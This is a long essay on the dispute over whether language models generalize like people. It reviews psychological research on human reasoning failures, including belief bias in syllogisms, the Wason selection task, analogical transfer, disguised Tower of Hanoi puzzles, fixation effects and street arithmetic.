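Chen and colleagues propose judging machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* in April 2026, Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence responds that this treats people and language models as comparable black boxes when only people are black boxes. He argues that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, the one from which we formed the concept of intelligence, and that nobody fully understands how the brain produces it, whereas engineers designed language models and we know the principle they work on, statistical prediction of the next token.

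Vannacci argues in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an Italian essay on the letter, that we infer other people are intelligent because that best explains their behaviour. A language model's known mechanism already explains its behaviour sufficiently, he says, so we have no need to suppose that it understands anything. It may be hard to trace how a model arrived at a particular answer, but in his view that makes it complicated, not mysterious. He allows that a machine could in principle be generally intelligent, but to establish this, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

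The obvious reply is that knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't tell us what it learned in order to do it. *Against LLM reductionism* argues that we don't know which advanced capabilities can arise from training on next-token prediction. Qu and Gomes found something like a plan of operations inside a model working on word problems, which nobody could have inferred from the training objective. Saying that a model predicts the next token describes its output but leaves open whether the prediction comes from a memorized phrase or a calculation.

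Vannacci's test also seems too strict for anything physical to pass. A language model's mechanism produces everything it does, so no behaviour could show that the mechanism was insufficient. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, the same test would remove our reason for calling people intelligent. He could answer that people are intelligent whatever we discover, because the concept comes from them. But then the difference between people and language models would depend on where the concept came from, and our ignorance about the brain would no longer matter.

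Quattrociocchi and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing only that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, yet nobody credits the pigeons with general reasoning on that account. On this view, evidence about the process still matters, including how a system handles errors and unfamiliar cases. Vannacci's argument would be unaffected even if models matched people on every altered problem or never made another mistake, so neither the human failure rates that the other side cites nor the models' own failures can count for or against it.

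## How far human logic depends on familiar content

Human failure rates matter to almost everyone in the dispute over AI generalization. Psychologists have measured failures in logic mainly with syllogisms and the Wason selection task. In both, a problem's content affects how people reason, though the size of the effect depends on the question and the people tested.

### Two arguments about students

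An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. To illustrate belief bias, Lampinen and colleagues compare two syllogisms:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

People often call the first argument valid, and they are much less likely to say so of the second. Both are invalid for the same reason. All the students are readers, but the readers who write essays, or who are professors, need not include any students. If no student wrote essays, the premises of the first argument could still be true, but its conclusion would be false. This flaw is easy to miss in the first argument because the conclusion happens to be true, and easier to notice in the second because the conclusion is odd. Someone who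 accepts the first and rejects the second is right about the second, but may have rejected it only because its conclusion is odd.

Psychologists had reported this bias since the 1920s, but many of the early studies were weak. For example, people often read "all A are B" as also meaning "all B are A", so an apparent bias might only be a misreading. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, avoided this problem by using only premises of the forms "No A are B" and "Some C are B", which mean the same in either direction. They tested 120 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in three experiments. Most read passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles, that contained the premises, and then judged whether a single conclusion followed, assuming that everything in the passage was true.

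One pair of premises was "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive". These premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. They do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows this is true, because both premises could hold even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

The figures below are the percentages of students who said that the conclusion followed.

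| Type of argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8 | 13 | 6 |

When logic and belief agreed, the students were right about nine times in ten. When they conflicted, the students were right 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments, no better than chance. Later writers often quote the highest figure. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, say that people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time, which fits only the first and smallest experiment. Across all 120 students, the rate was about 71%. Logic still mattered. Students accepted unbelievable conclusions more than half the time when the arguments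 were valid, but only about a tenth of the time when they were invalid.

Evans and colleagues tested several other explanations for these results. In the second experiment, one group saw the premises without a passage and another did not have to explain their answers, but neither group differed significantly from the rest. In the third, the instructions told students to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed from the given statements, and the bias remained. The researchers concluded that if people were failing to accept the logical task, it was because they were unable to.

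The third experiment also gave each student two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, on different topics. Sixteen of the 32 students accepted the first. Nine of those 16 accepted the second, as did eight of the 16 who rejected the first. A student's first answer therefore barely predicted the second, so the averages do not reflect a split between students who reason logically and students who do not.

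In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations of why belief affects people's judgments more when an argument is invalid. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if the conclusion is hard to believe. The other is that they misunderstand logical necessity, and accept a conclusion that is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them. The Plymouth recordings of students thinking aloud suggest that the first explanation is incomplete. Students who worked from the premises to the conclusion showed the least bias, but they still accepted more than half of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

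Some of this behaviour would be sensible outside a laboratory. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so people have reason to doubt it. That might excuse students for rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, although Evans and colleagues had told them to take the premises as true. It doesn't excuse them for accepting invalid arguments because they agreed with the conclusions.

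### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised his selection task in the 1960s. One version uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver must choose only the cards that need to be turned over to check whether the rule has been violated. Only a D paired with a number other than 3 would violate it.

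- **D** needs turning, because the number on the back might not be 3.
- **K** does not, because the rule makes no claim about cards with a K.
- **3** does not, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 as well.
- **7** needs turning, because there might be a D on the back.

Most people turn the D, and many also turn the 3, but few turn the 7. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites an early study in which 46% of participants chose the equivalent of D and 3, 33% chose D alone, and only 4% chose the correct pair, D and 7.

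Mathematicians also often fail the puzzle, although their work consists largely of proofs. For *Mathematicians and the Selection Task*, Inglis and Simpson (2004) emailed it to students and staff at the University of Warwick. Among 123 history students, 8% chose the correct pair, compared with 29% of 260 mathematics students and 43% of 21 mathematics staff. The staff result represents only nine people and did not differ significantly from the mathematics students' result. The conditions were uncontrolled, so some participants may have answered in a hurry.

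The mathematicians also made different mistakes. A third of the historians chose D and 3, compared with 6% of the mathematics students, who more often chose D alone. Inglis and Simpson suspect that both groups are first tempted by D and 3, but that mathematicians habitually check their work, notice that the 3 is unnecessary and drop it. They suggest that some mathematicians then stop before noticing that the 7 is needed. A small set of interviews gave this idea some support. One senior lecturer said that few mathematicians think about the formal definition of "if … then" when they write a proof.

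### Beer instead of letters

The puzzle becomes much easier when the cards represent drinkers in a bar. The rule is now that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people see at once that they should check what the 16-year-old is drinking and how old the beer drinker is. Those cards correspond to the 7 and the D. In a version that Richard Griggs and James Cox published in 1982, participants imagined themselves as police officers looking for underage drinkers. According to Nautilus, 75% of them solved it.

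Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) collected 228 experiments in *The Wason Selection Task*. They sorted the rules into abstract ones, such as those about letters and numbers; everyday ones, such as those about how someone travels to a particular city; and rules about what people may or must do, such as the drinking age. The table gives each choice as a percentage of the four most common selections, using the letters and numbers from the Warwick version.

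| Type of rule | D only | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract (104 experiments) | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday (44 experiments) | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| What people may or must do (80 experiments) | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

These percentages leave out the less common selections, which makes the success rates somewhat higher than they would be if everyone were counted. That may help explain why 19% is well above the 4% and 8% in the individual studies. Even so, an everyday topic helped a little, and a rule about permitted behaviour helped a great deal.

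Familiarity with the particular rule seemed at first to explain the improvement. In 1972, Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues found that British participants reasoned well about a postal rule that required a more expensive stamp on a sealed letter. Griggs and Cox could not reproduce this result with Americans, nor could they reproduce an earlier one about travel, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. Perhaps the British participants were remembering people who had paid too little. But in later studies, participants reasoned well about rules they had never come across, provided that the researchers explained the reason for them. One such rule required anyone entering an imaginary country to have a form listing cholera, to prevent disease. Psychology in Action reports that researchers at the time concluded that people must be using knowledge more abstract than particular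 memories but more concrete than formal logic.

The two kinds of puzzle also differ in the question people have to answer. Ken Manktelow and David Over, whose work Oaksford and Chater discuss, pointed out that a rule about behaviour is not false when somebody breaks it. A 16-year-old with a beer does not refute the drinking age, whereas a D with a 7 on the back refutes the claim about the cards. Comparing beer with letters therefore changes the question as well as the content, and probably exaggerates how much depends on content alone. The students and professors are a cleaner example of a content effect because the question stays the same.

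### Four explanations and their predictions

Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the selection task and called this number "embarrassing for cognitive science". Four of them matter most here because they differ on what people are doing when they fail the task.

Jonathan Evans proposed that people tend to choose the cards that the rule mentions, which he called matching bias. Given the rule about D and 3, they turn D and 3. The theory predicts that people will do much better on the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is not a 3 on the other", without being any more logical, because D and 3 are then the correct cards. In experiments with rules containing "not", people did favour the number that the rule named, but their choice between the two letters mostly followed the logic. The bias disappeared with realistic material or clearer wording. Matching bias therefore explains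 much of people's difficulty with the abstract version, but not why the beer version is easier.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people learn sets of rules for common kinds of situation, which they called pragmatic reasoning schemas. The schema for permission has four rules, including that someone who has not met the precondition must not take the action. A person who recognizes the drinking law as a permission applies this rule and checks the 16-year-old. The theory predicts that people will succeed with any rule they recognize as a permission, even an unfamiliar one, as they did with the cholera form. According to the supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a later paper by Ragni's team, the theory's weakness is that it doesn't explain how the puzzle triggers the right schema.

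Leda Cosmides gave an evolutionary explanation in 1989. She proposed that natural selection gave people a specialized ability to detect cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. People should therefore do well when a rule makes a benefit depend on a requirement. In one of her rules, a man in an imaginary tribe may eat cassava root, a rare aphrodisiac, only if he has a facial tattoo, which marks him as married.

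Cosmides predicted that people would look for cheats even when the logically correct choice was to check something else. If the rule is "if a man has a tattoo, he may eat cassava root", the logically correct choice is to check tattooed men and men not eating cassava. Participants asked to enforce the rule instead checked men without tattoos and men eating cassava, who might be cheating. This is strong evidence that the topic was not simply making them better at formal logic. But people using a general schema for permission rules would check the same men, and critics including Cheng and Holyoak found improvements with rules that did not involve a social bargain. According to the supplement, an inborn module is also hard to reconcile with evidence that any rule becomes easier once its counterexamples are relevant and easy to picture.

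Unlike the others, the fourth explanation treats the usual answer as a good one. Oaksford and Chater say that people choose the cards they expect to learn the most from. Their example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Someone testing this might question a person who has eaten tripe, one who hasn't, one who feels sick, or one who feels fine. These four people correspond to the D, K, 3 and 7 cards.

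Their calculation compares two hypotheses, one that everyone who eats tripe gets sick, and the other that tripe makes no difference. Uncertainty about which is true is measured in bits, as −Σ *P*(*H*) log₂ *P*(*H*), where *P*(*H*) is the probability of each hypothesis. If both are equally likely, this comes to one bit. The value of questioning someone is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose that one person in ten eats tripe and that one in ten of everyone else feels sick anyway. The formula then gives these values:

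- Questioning the tripe eater removes 0.76 bits on average, because either answer is revealing.
- Questioning the sick person removes 0.16 bits. Most sick people would turn out to have eaten tripe if the hypothesis were true, and few if it were false.
- Questioning the healthy person removes 0.05 bits. A healthy tripe eater would settle the matter, but one is unlikely to turn up.
- Questioning the person who avoids tripe removes nothing.

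In abstract versions of the Wason selection task, people consistently choose some cards more often than others. When Oaksford and Chater pooled 34 such versions with 845 participants, 89% chose the equivalent of the D, 62% the 3, 25% the 7 and 16% the K.

The order depends on tripe eaters and sick people being rare, which Oaksford and Chater assume is typical of the things people form hypotheses about. When the things are common, the card like the 7 becomes more useful than the one like the 3. In a 1970 experiment by Johnson-Laird and Wason, participants had to test whether all the triangles in a collection were black, knowing that it held 15 black and 15 white shapes. All of them asked to see every white shape, since any of these might have been a triangle, and nobody asked for more than nine black ones.

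For rules about behaviour, Oaksford and Chater assume that people choose what to check by weighing benefits and harms, rather than by how much information they would gain. Someone checking drinkers wants to catch offenders without wasting effort. In an experiment by Kris Kirby that they analyse, 71% of participants chose to check whether a four-year-old was drinking beer. Only 39% did so after a warning that they could be fired for checking an innocent customer. The logic of the rule was the same both times, so people were also weighing how likely an offence was and how a mistake would harm them.

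### Whether the usual answer is a mistake

If Oaksford and Chater are right, people who turn the D and the 3 are sensibly asking whether a general hypothesis is likely to be true, and their strategy would serve them well in daily life. The textbook answer assumes that a good test of a hypothesis must be able to refute it, a view the two researchers say philosophers of science have largely abandoned. They caution that a good fit between their model and people's choices shows that the model organizes the data, but that the choices are rational only if the world is as the model assumes.

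The main difficulty for this defence is Wason's instructions, which asked only about the four cards. Turning over the 3 can never reveal a violation among them. Participants who treat the four as a sample of cards in general are answering a different question. People often do this in conversation, and it may be reasonable, but it is still a failure to answer the question asked.

Ragni's team disputes the theory for a different reason. If people chose each card separately, according to its own value, the popularity of the individual cards would determine how often they chose each combination. The team ran 10,000 simulated versions of each experiment on that assumption. Real participants' combinations were more predictable than the simulated ones, which suggests that people choose the cards together. The team concluded that the only theory to survive was its own, in which people first think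 of examples that fit the rule and only sometimes look for counterexamples. In the abstract of *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), critics reply that this theory "often fails to account for the data" and that psychologists are still far from eliminating the rivals.

The selection task supports the reply that people fail too only if the usual answer is wrong, and on Oaksford and Chater's view it may not be. A defender of the models could accept their view and excuse a model that turns the 3, but would need evidence that the model was also seeking information and not just repeating the letters and numbers in the rule. Belief bias is a safer example of human failure, because the students who accepted invalid arguments had clear instructions to judge whether the conclusion followed.

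### White bears and Mr. Smith

Almost all of these participants were university students. Luria's interviews, which Scott Alexander cited as a sign that logic depends on culture, involved much less educated people. In 1931 and 1932 Luria questioned villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, many of whom could not read. He published the results decades later in a book translated as *Cognitive Development* (1976). In his best-known question, he told them that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are.

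One man answered that he didn't know, that he had seen a black bear, and that each place has its own animals. When Luria pressed him to go by the words alone, he said that only someone who had been there could answer. A younger man from a collective farm, who was listening, then said that, going by Luria's words, the bears must be white. Villagers with a little schooling or experience of collective farming generally answered such questions easily. Those without either did better with subjects they knew, such as growing cotton, and often refused to draw conclusions about anything else. Luria took this as evidence that abstract reasoning develops with education and new forms of work.

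One objection is that the man was refusing the exercise, not failing to reason. He consistently applied a reasonable principle, that one shouldn't vouch for what one hasn't seen. He was also talking to educated strangers during the forced collectivization of agriculture, when it may have been wise to speak cautiously.

In an example from the American psychologist Sylvia Scribner, an interviewer told a Kpelle villager in Liberia that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr. Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr. Smith is a Kpelle man. The villager replied that he could answer if he knew Mr. Smith in person, but he didn't, so he could not. His reply shows that he could reason from a conditional rule about something that was not in front of him, but he would not treat the interviewer's premises as a reason to believe anything about Mr. Smith. Scribner also observed that when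 unschooled villagers justified an answer by referring to the premises, the answer was usually correct.

Scribner and Michael Cole then compared groups among the Vai, another Liberian people, to find out what schooling contributes (*The Psychology of Literacy*, 1981). Some Vai learn to read English at school, some learn Arabic by studying the Qur'an, and some learn the Vai script from friends and relatives. This let the researchers separate the effects of schooling from those of literacy. Schooling in English improved people's answers to syllogisms, and especially their ability to explain those answers from the premises. The other two kinds of literacy brought no such general benefit.

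Schooling may teach people to reason, or it may teach them to accept a stranger's premises and answer from them, as exams require. Scribner and Cole's results fit the second explanation better, though they don't rule out the first. Either way, Luria's interviews are better evidence that a low score can reflect a different idea of what the question is for than that unschooled people lack logic. It is harder to explain the Plymouth students' errors this way, since the students had years of schooling and the researchers had told them to assume the premises.

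### Time, instructions and training

People who take longer over these problems tend to do better on them. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants answered more slowly and less accurately when logic and belief conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* reports similar evidence from inspection times, which it explains by proposing that people notice the conflict and then need time to resolve it. On the selection task, slower participants in the new data from Lampinen and colleagues were more often right. But this does not show that extra time would help the faster ones, since people who care about the answer probably also take longer.

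Clearer instructions have helped less than one might hope. In the third Plymouth experiment, students given strictly worded instructions still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, about the same share as in the second. Researchers have also tried to correct people's mistake on the selection task with prompts that draw attention to the card they missed. Oaksford and Chater report that even after strong prompting, only 42% ended up with the right pair. This qualifies the claim that people, unlike models, correct a mistake once somebody points it out.

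Some kinds of training help. Cheng, Holyoak and two colleagues reported in 1986 that teaching people about the nature of obligations improved their choices on the selection task, while teaching them formal rules of inference did not. Repeated practice with feedback also works. Khemlani (2018) reports in *50 years of the selection task* that participants who learned how they had done switched from cards that fit the rule to cards that might refute it. Longer study of mathematics may also have an effect, though it is hard to tell whether mathematics improves reasoning or attracts people who already reason well. *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study*, by Inglis and Simpson, describes further studies that cast doubt on general intelligence as the explanation for the difference between mathematics and arts students. The human baseline on these puzzles can therefore be anywhere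 from 4% to about 75%, depending on who takes part, what the cards are about and what the participants have practised.

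## How people fare when a known problem is changed or disguised

The syllogisms and the selection task test whether people can reason about unfamiliar content. The kiwi problem raises a narrower question, because the models could already solve the original and went wrong after someone changed it. Psychologists have put people in a similar position since the 1940s. Some experiments disguised a problem, giving it new characters and objects but the same solution, to see whether people would reuse a method they had already seen. Others altered a problem, as the Apple team did with its kiwi question. People often fail both tests, but many succeed after a little help, and the kind of help that works suggests whether they lacked an ability or overlooked something they knew.

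### A general and a tumour

The best-known experiments on disguised problems test transfer, the use of something learned on one problem to solve a different one. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The task is to find a way to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

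One good answer to Duncker's tumour problem is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Each ray is harmless on its way in, but together they are strong enough to destroy the tumour where they meet. Only two of the 42 people Duncker tested thought of this, both after prompting. Far more suggested sending the rays down the gullet (29%) or cutting a way through to the tumour (40%), which the problem rules out. People seem to miss the answer partly because they don't think of rays as something they can divide. When Duncker wrote "particles" instead of "rays", more people found it.

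Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same structure. A general needs his whole army to capture a fortress at the centre of a country, with roads leading to it from all sides. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off an explosion. He divides the army and sends each group down a different road so that they all arrive together. A reader who sees that the general corresponds to the doctor, the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour can work out the medical answer from the military one.

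Gick and Holyoak point out that someone who has read the story can still fail in at least three ways. She may be unable to apply it even when she tries, she may be unable to recall it, or she may remember it well but not notice that it is relevant. They ran five experiments with undergraduates to separate these possibilities.

In the first experiment, ten students read the story, kept it in front of them and tried to use it. All ten proposed the converging rays, three of them after a reminder to go back to the story. None of the ten students in a comparison group without a story did. The second experiment used printed booklets because the experimenter in the first had talked to the students and might have steered them. In the fourth, students memorized three stories, only one of them about the general, for what they took to be a memory test. Some then read a sentence saying that one of the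 earlier stories might give them a hint, but not which story or how to use it. In the fifth, students memorized only the general's story and at first got no hint.

The table counts partly correct versions of the converging-rays answer as solutions.

| What the students had | Solved the tumour problem (%) | Number of students |
|---|---|---|
| No story (second experiment) | 8 | 50 |
| Story memorized among three, no hint (fourth) | 20 | 15 |
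| Story memorized alone, no hint (fifth) | 41 | 17 |
| Story in front of them, with a hint (second) | 76 | 47 |
| Story memorized among three, with a hint (fourth) | 92 | 12 |

The groups in the fourth experiment were small, but the contrast between 20% and 92% is too large to be luck. Memory does not explain it either, since both groups recalled the story about equally well, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Two of the three students who succeeded without the hint gave only part of the answer and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps one student in 15 had noticed the connection. Most of the students who failed therefore did so because they didn't notice that the story could help.

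Gick and Holyoak also tried to make it easier to notice that the story was relevant. In the fifth experiment, another 20 students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the story, as a scientist might come across a useful idea while stuck. This made no difference, as seven of them found the answer after reading the story, the same number as among the 17 who had read it first. Across both groups, 43% had solved the problem before anyone suggested using the story, and 76% had solved it afterwards.

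About a quarter of the students still failed after the suggestion, so noticing the parallel was not the only difficulty. In the first experiment, one group read a different story, in which the general discovers a road without mines. One student in that group concluded only that the doctor, like the general, would need extra information, a parallel too vague to help. In the third experiment, 45 students had to solve the general's problem themselves before they turned to the tumour. Twenty-two thought of splitting the army, but only nine of them went on to suggest converging rays, even though the instructions told them to use their first answers as hints if they could. Most students had written down about three ideas for the general, which may have hidden the useful one.

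Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment at Purdue University in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students with the hint did significantly better. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often spontaneously use worked examples as guides to new problems in the same subject. Such transfer is much less common when the two problems come from different fields and look different on the surface. In another experiment, with six minutes between the stories and the radiation problem, students showed weak transfer if the setting stayed the same and none if it changed.

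Cushen's (2012) thesis, *Analogical Problem Solving: A Common Explanation, but a Rare Observation*, contrasts the common belief that creative thinking depends on distant analogies with the lack of evidence for spontaneous transfer in laboratory studies. Laboratory studies may miss some spontaneous transfer, because students who have just finished a memory test have little reason to think that the next task is related. One of Gick and Holyoak's students said he had found the answer by remembering an advertisement about expensive light bulbs, in which a company repaired a broken filament by pointing lasers at it from all sides. He had also read the general's story, so either could have given him the idea.

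### Monsters in place of discs

A disguise can make a problem harder even for someone who has the rules in front of her and doesn't need to remember an earlier problem. The Tower of Hanoi, the disc puzzle in the Apple paper, has several disguised versions with exactly the same positions and moves. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) describes two. In both, three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes, and the solver has to get each monster to hold the globe that matches its size.

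In the passing version, the monsters hand globes to one another.

1. Only one globe may move at a time.
2. A monster holding two globes may pass on only the larger.
3. No monster may receive a globe if it already holds a larger one.

Here the monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the discs, but the roles of large and small are reversed.

In the changing version, each monster keeps its globe and alters the globe's size.

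1. Only one globe may change at a time.
2. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe.
3. No monster may change its globe to the size of a globe that a larger monster holds.

This time the monsters correspond to the discs, and the size of a monster's globe shows which peg the monster is on. The shortest solution takes five moves in both versions.

John Hayes and Herbert Simon, who began this work in the 1970s, found that people took about twice as long to solve the changing version as the passing version. In 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared a wider range of retellings. The hardest took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the ordinary tower of discs and pegs. The length of the solution and the number of available moves can't explain the difference, since they are the same in every version.

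Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference in difficulty to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once. To check whether a move is legal, a solver compares sizes, which is quick when one monster holds both globes. When two monsters hold them, the solver has to keep one size in mind, and in the changing version has to imagine a size that no globe has yet. The extra effort on each move is slight, but it leaves no room for planning. People spent most of their time making slow moves that left them as far from the goal as when they started. Once practice had made the rules automatic, they could plan two moves ahead, and they then finished in about a minute, at a similar speed in every version.

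These solvers planned well once the rules no longer filled their memory, and they had not overlooked anything. Marcus excuses people's failures when they come from limited memory, and this evidence suggests that the excuse applies even to a five-move puzzle if its rules are awkward enough. The experiments measured only how long people took, but many of the slow solvers would fail a test with a strict time limit.

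The size of the effect depends on the equipment. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved the changing version in half the time when they could move objects on a screen instead of using pencil and paper. It also reports a much smaller gap between easy and hard versions than the earlier studies had found. A picture of the current position reduces how much the solver has to remember.

Familiarity also affects performance. *What's the Problem?*, in the *American Journal of Psychology*, compares the ordinary Tower of Hanoi with a version about exchanging clothes and another about a tea ceremony, which was foreign to the participants. They did as well with the clothes as with the discs, but worse with the tea ceremony, especially when the task demanded more of their memory. Practice on the discs or the clothes helped them with later versions, but practice on the tea ceremony did not.

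### When practice gets in the way

So far, earlier experience has at worst failed to help. It can also do harm, which psychologists call fixation, or the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. This is closer to the skeptic's claim that language models apply a practised pattern where it doesn't belong.

Abraham Luchins used water-measuring puzzles in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942) to show that people can keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available. In one puzzle, you have jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and need exactly 100. You fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles that needed this method, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The same method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is simpler to fill the 23-unit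 jar and pour off 3.

Most people who had practised the recipe used it again, while people who had not practised it usually used the shorter solution. Using four steps instead of two is hardly a failure of reasoning, so a later puzzle was a better test. It had jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The recipe gives 42, and the only simple solution is 28 − 3. Many of the practised solvers could not find it in the time allowed, although it is easier than the puzzles they had just solved. Luchins also had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the puzzles with a short solution. This helped some of them, but by no means all.

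Skilled people also miss better solutions when a familiar one is available, at least below the highest level. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave strong chess players a position they could win either by a well-known sequence or by a shorter, less familiar one. Many found the familiar win and then failed to find the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, players of the same strength did find the shorter one. The familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in better players.

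In a companion study, the same researchers recorded players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the win they already had. They were making an effort and had the skill to find the shorter win, but their first idea was directing their attention without their knowing it.

The tumour experiments produced fixation as a side effect. Students who read about the general's divided army offered 1.2 other ideas on average, compared with 2.1 among students who read no story. Only 2% of them suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of the others. In the third experiment, some students carried over a solution that did not work. Of the 24 who had suggested that the general send small groups one after another down a single road, ten went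 on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, which hits the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Only three of the other 21 suggested it. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including ones the students later rejected, so some of the ten may have known it would not work.

Words can have the same effect. In a standard test of creative thinking, people look for one word that links three others, such as "match" for "tennis", "same" and "head". They do worse if they have just seen wrong answers. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) uses puzzles from *Only Connect*, a British quiz show whose contestants sort 16 words into four groups. The show's writers deliberately plant false connections. In one puzzle, "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro" suggest historical figures, but each belongs to a different group. Alavi Naeini and colleagues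 describe a theory that the more easily a misleading connection comes to mind, the harder it is to find the right one.

### Moses and the captain

Other experiments put a false detail in the question itself. The standard example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer two, although Noah built the ark. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, warned participants that some questions would contain mistakes and checked afterwards that they knew the story, but many still answered two. They were far less likely to do so when the question named Nixon instead, because he has too little in common with Noah for the sentence to feel right. Psychologists have reproduced the Moses illusion many times.

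People who know the story of Noah but answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark have failed to notice the wrong name, since they could have corrected it. A general warning isn't enough to make them do so. Emphasizing the name helps more. People spot the mistake more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", which prompts them to check whether it really was Moses. The habit that causes the error is also useful in ordinary conversation, where speakers often say the wrong name and a listener helps by answering the question they meant to ask.

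Something similar may explain why French children calculated a captain's age from the number of sheep and goats he had. If they knew the answer made no sense and gave it only because school rewards numbers, reminding children to think should help less than giving them a reason to care whether the answer makes sense.

The evidence from other word problems mostly agrees. Dewolf, Van Dooren and colleagues (2014) found that neither a printed warning that some problems were trickier than they looked nor pictures of the situation made pupils' answers more realistic. DeFranco and Curcio (1997) had sixth-graders calculate how many buses a group of pensioners would need, and almost none gave a sensible number of whole buses. When the same children had to telephone a company to order vehicles for an outing, most of them correctly rounded up. The children could divide and knew that buses are hired whole,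 but in the classroom they did not combine the two. The study involved only 20 children, and they ordered the vehicles after solving the classroom problem, so they had already had some practice.

### Sums in the market and sums at school

*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) found that five children who sold fruit and other goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil, calculated more accurately at their stalls than on paper. The researchers first posed as customers and asked the children, aged nine to 15, for prices and change. Later they gave the same children the same calculations on paper, as bare sums or short word problems. The children correctly answered 98% of the questions at their stalls, 74% of the word problems and 37% of the bare sums.

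A customer asked a 12-year-old selling coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each for four of them. The boy knew that three cost 105, so he added 30 and then 5 and said 140. When he had to multiply 35 by 4 on paper, he used the method he had learned at school, but he added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, and wrote 200. He did not check this answer with the method he had used for the customer, although 200 would have looked absurd to him at his stall.

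Five children are too few to establish a rate, but forty years later Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi (*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, *Nature*, 2025). Nearly all of the children handled complicated transactions correctly at work, and they also did well on imaginary purchases and on spoken problems about concrete things. But they could not solve equally hard or easier sums written in the abstract form that schools use.

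Having something concrete to calculate with helped the market children. The researchers tested several simpler explanations and ruled them out. The children hadn't memorized the answers and weren't getting help from others at the stall. Stress over the unfamiliar format didn't explain the gap, and neither did the risk of losing money through a mistake at work. So a reason to care, which may have helped DeFranco and Curcio's pupils, doesn't explain the market children's success.

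The study also included 471 pupils from nearby schools who had never sold anything. They did better than the market children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. The pupils relied on slow written methods and had trouble combining operations. In both groups, arithmetic skill transferred little beyond the setting where the children had learned it. A failure to notice similarities between problems explains this less well than it explains the tumour results. A market child who sees that a written sum is like a sale still has to read the notation and convert it into amounts of money, which nobody has taught her to do.

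### How often people manage unaided

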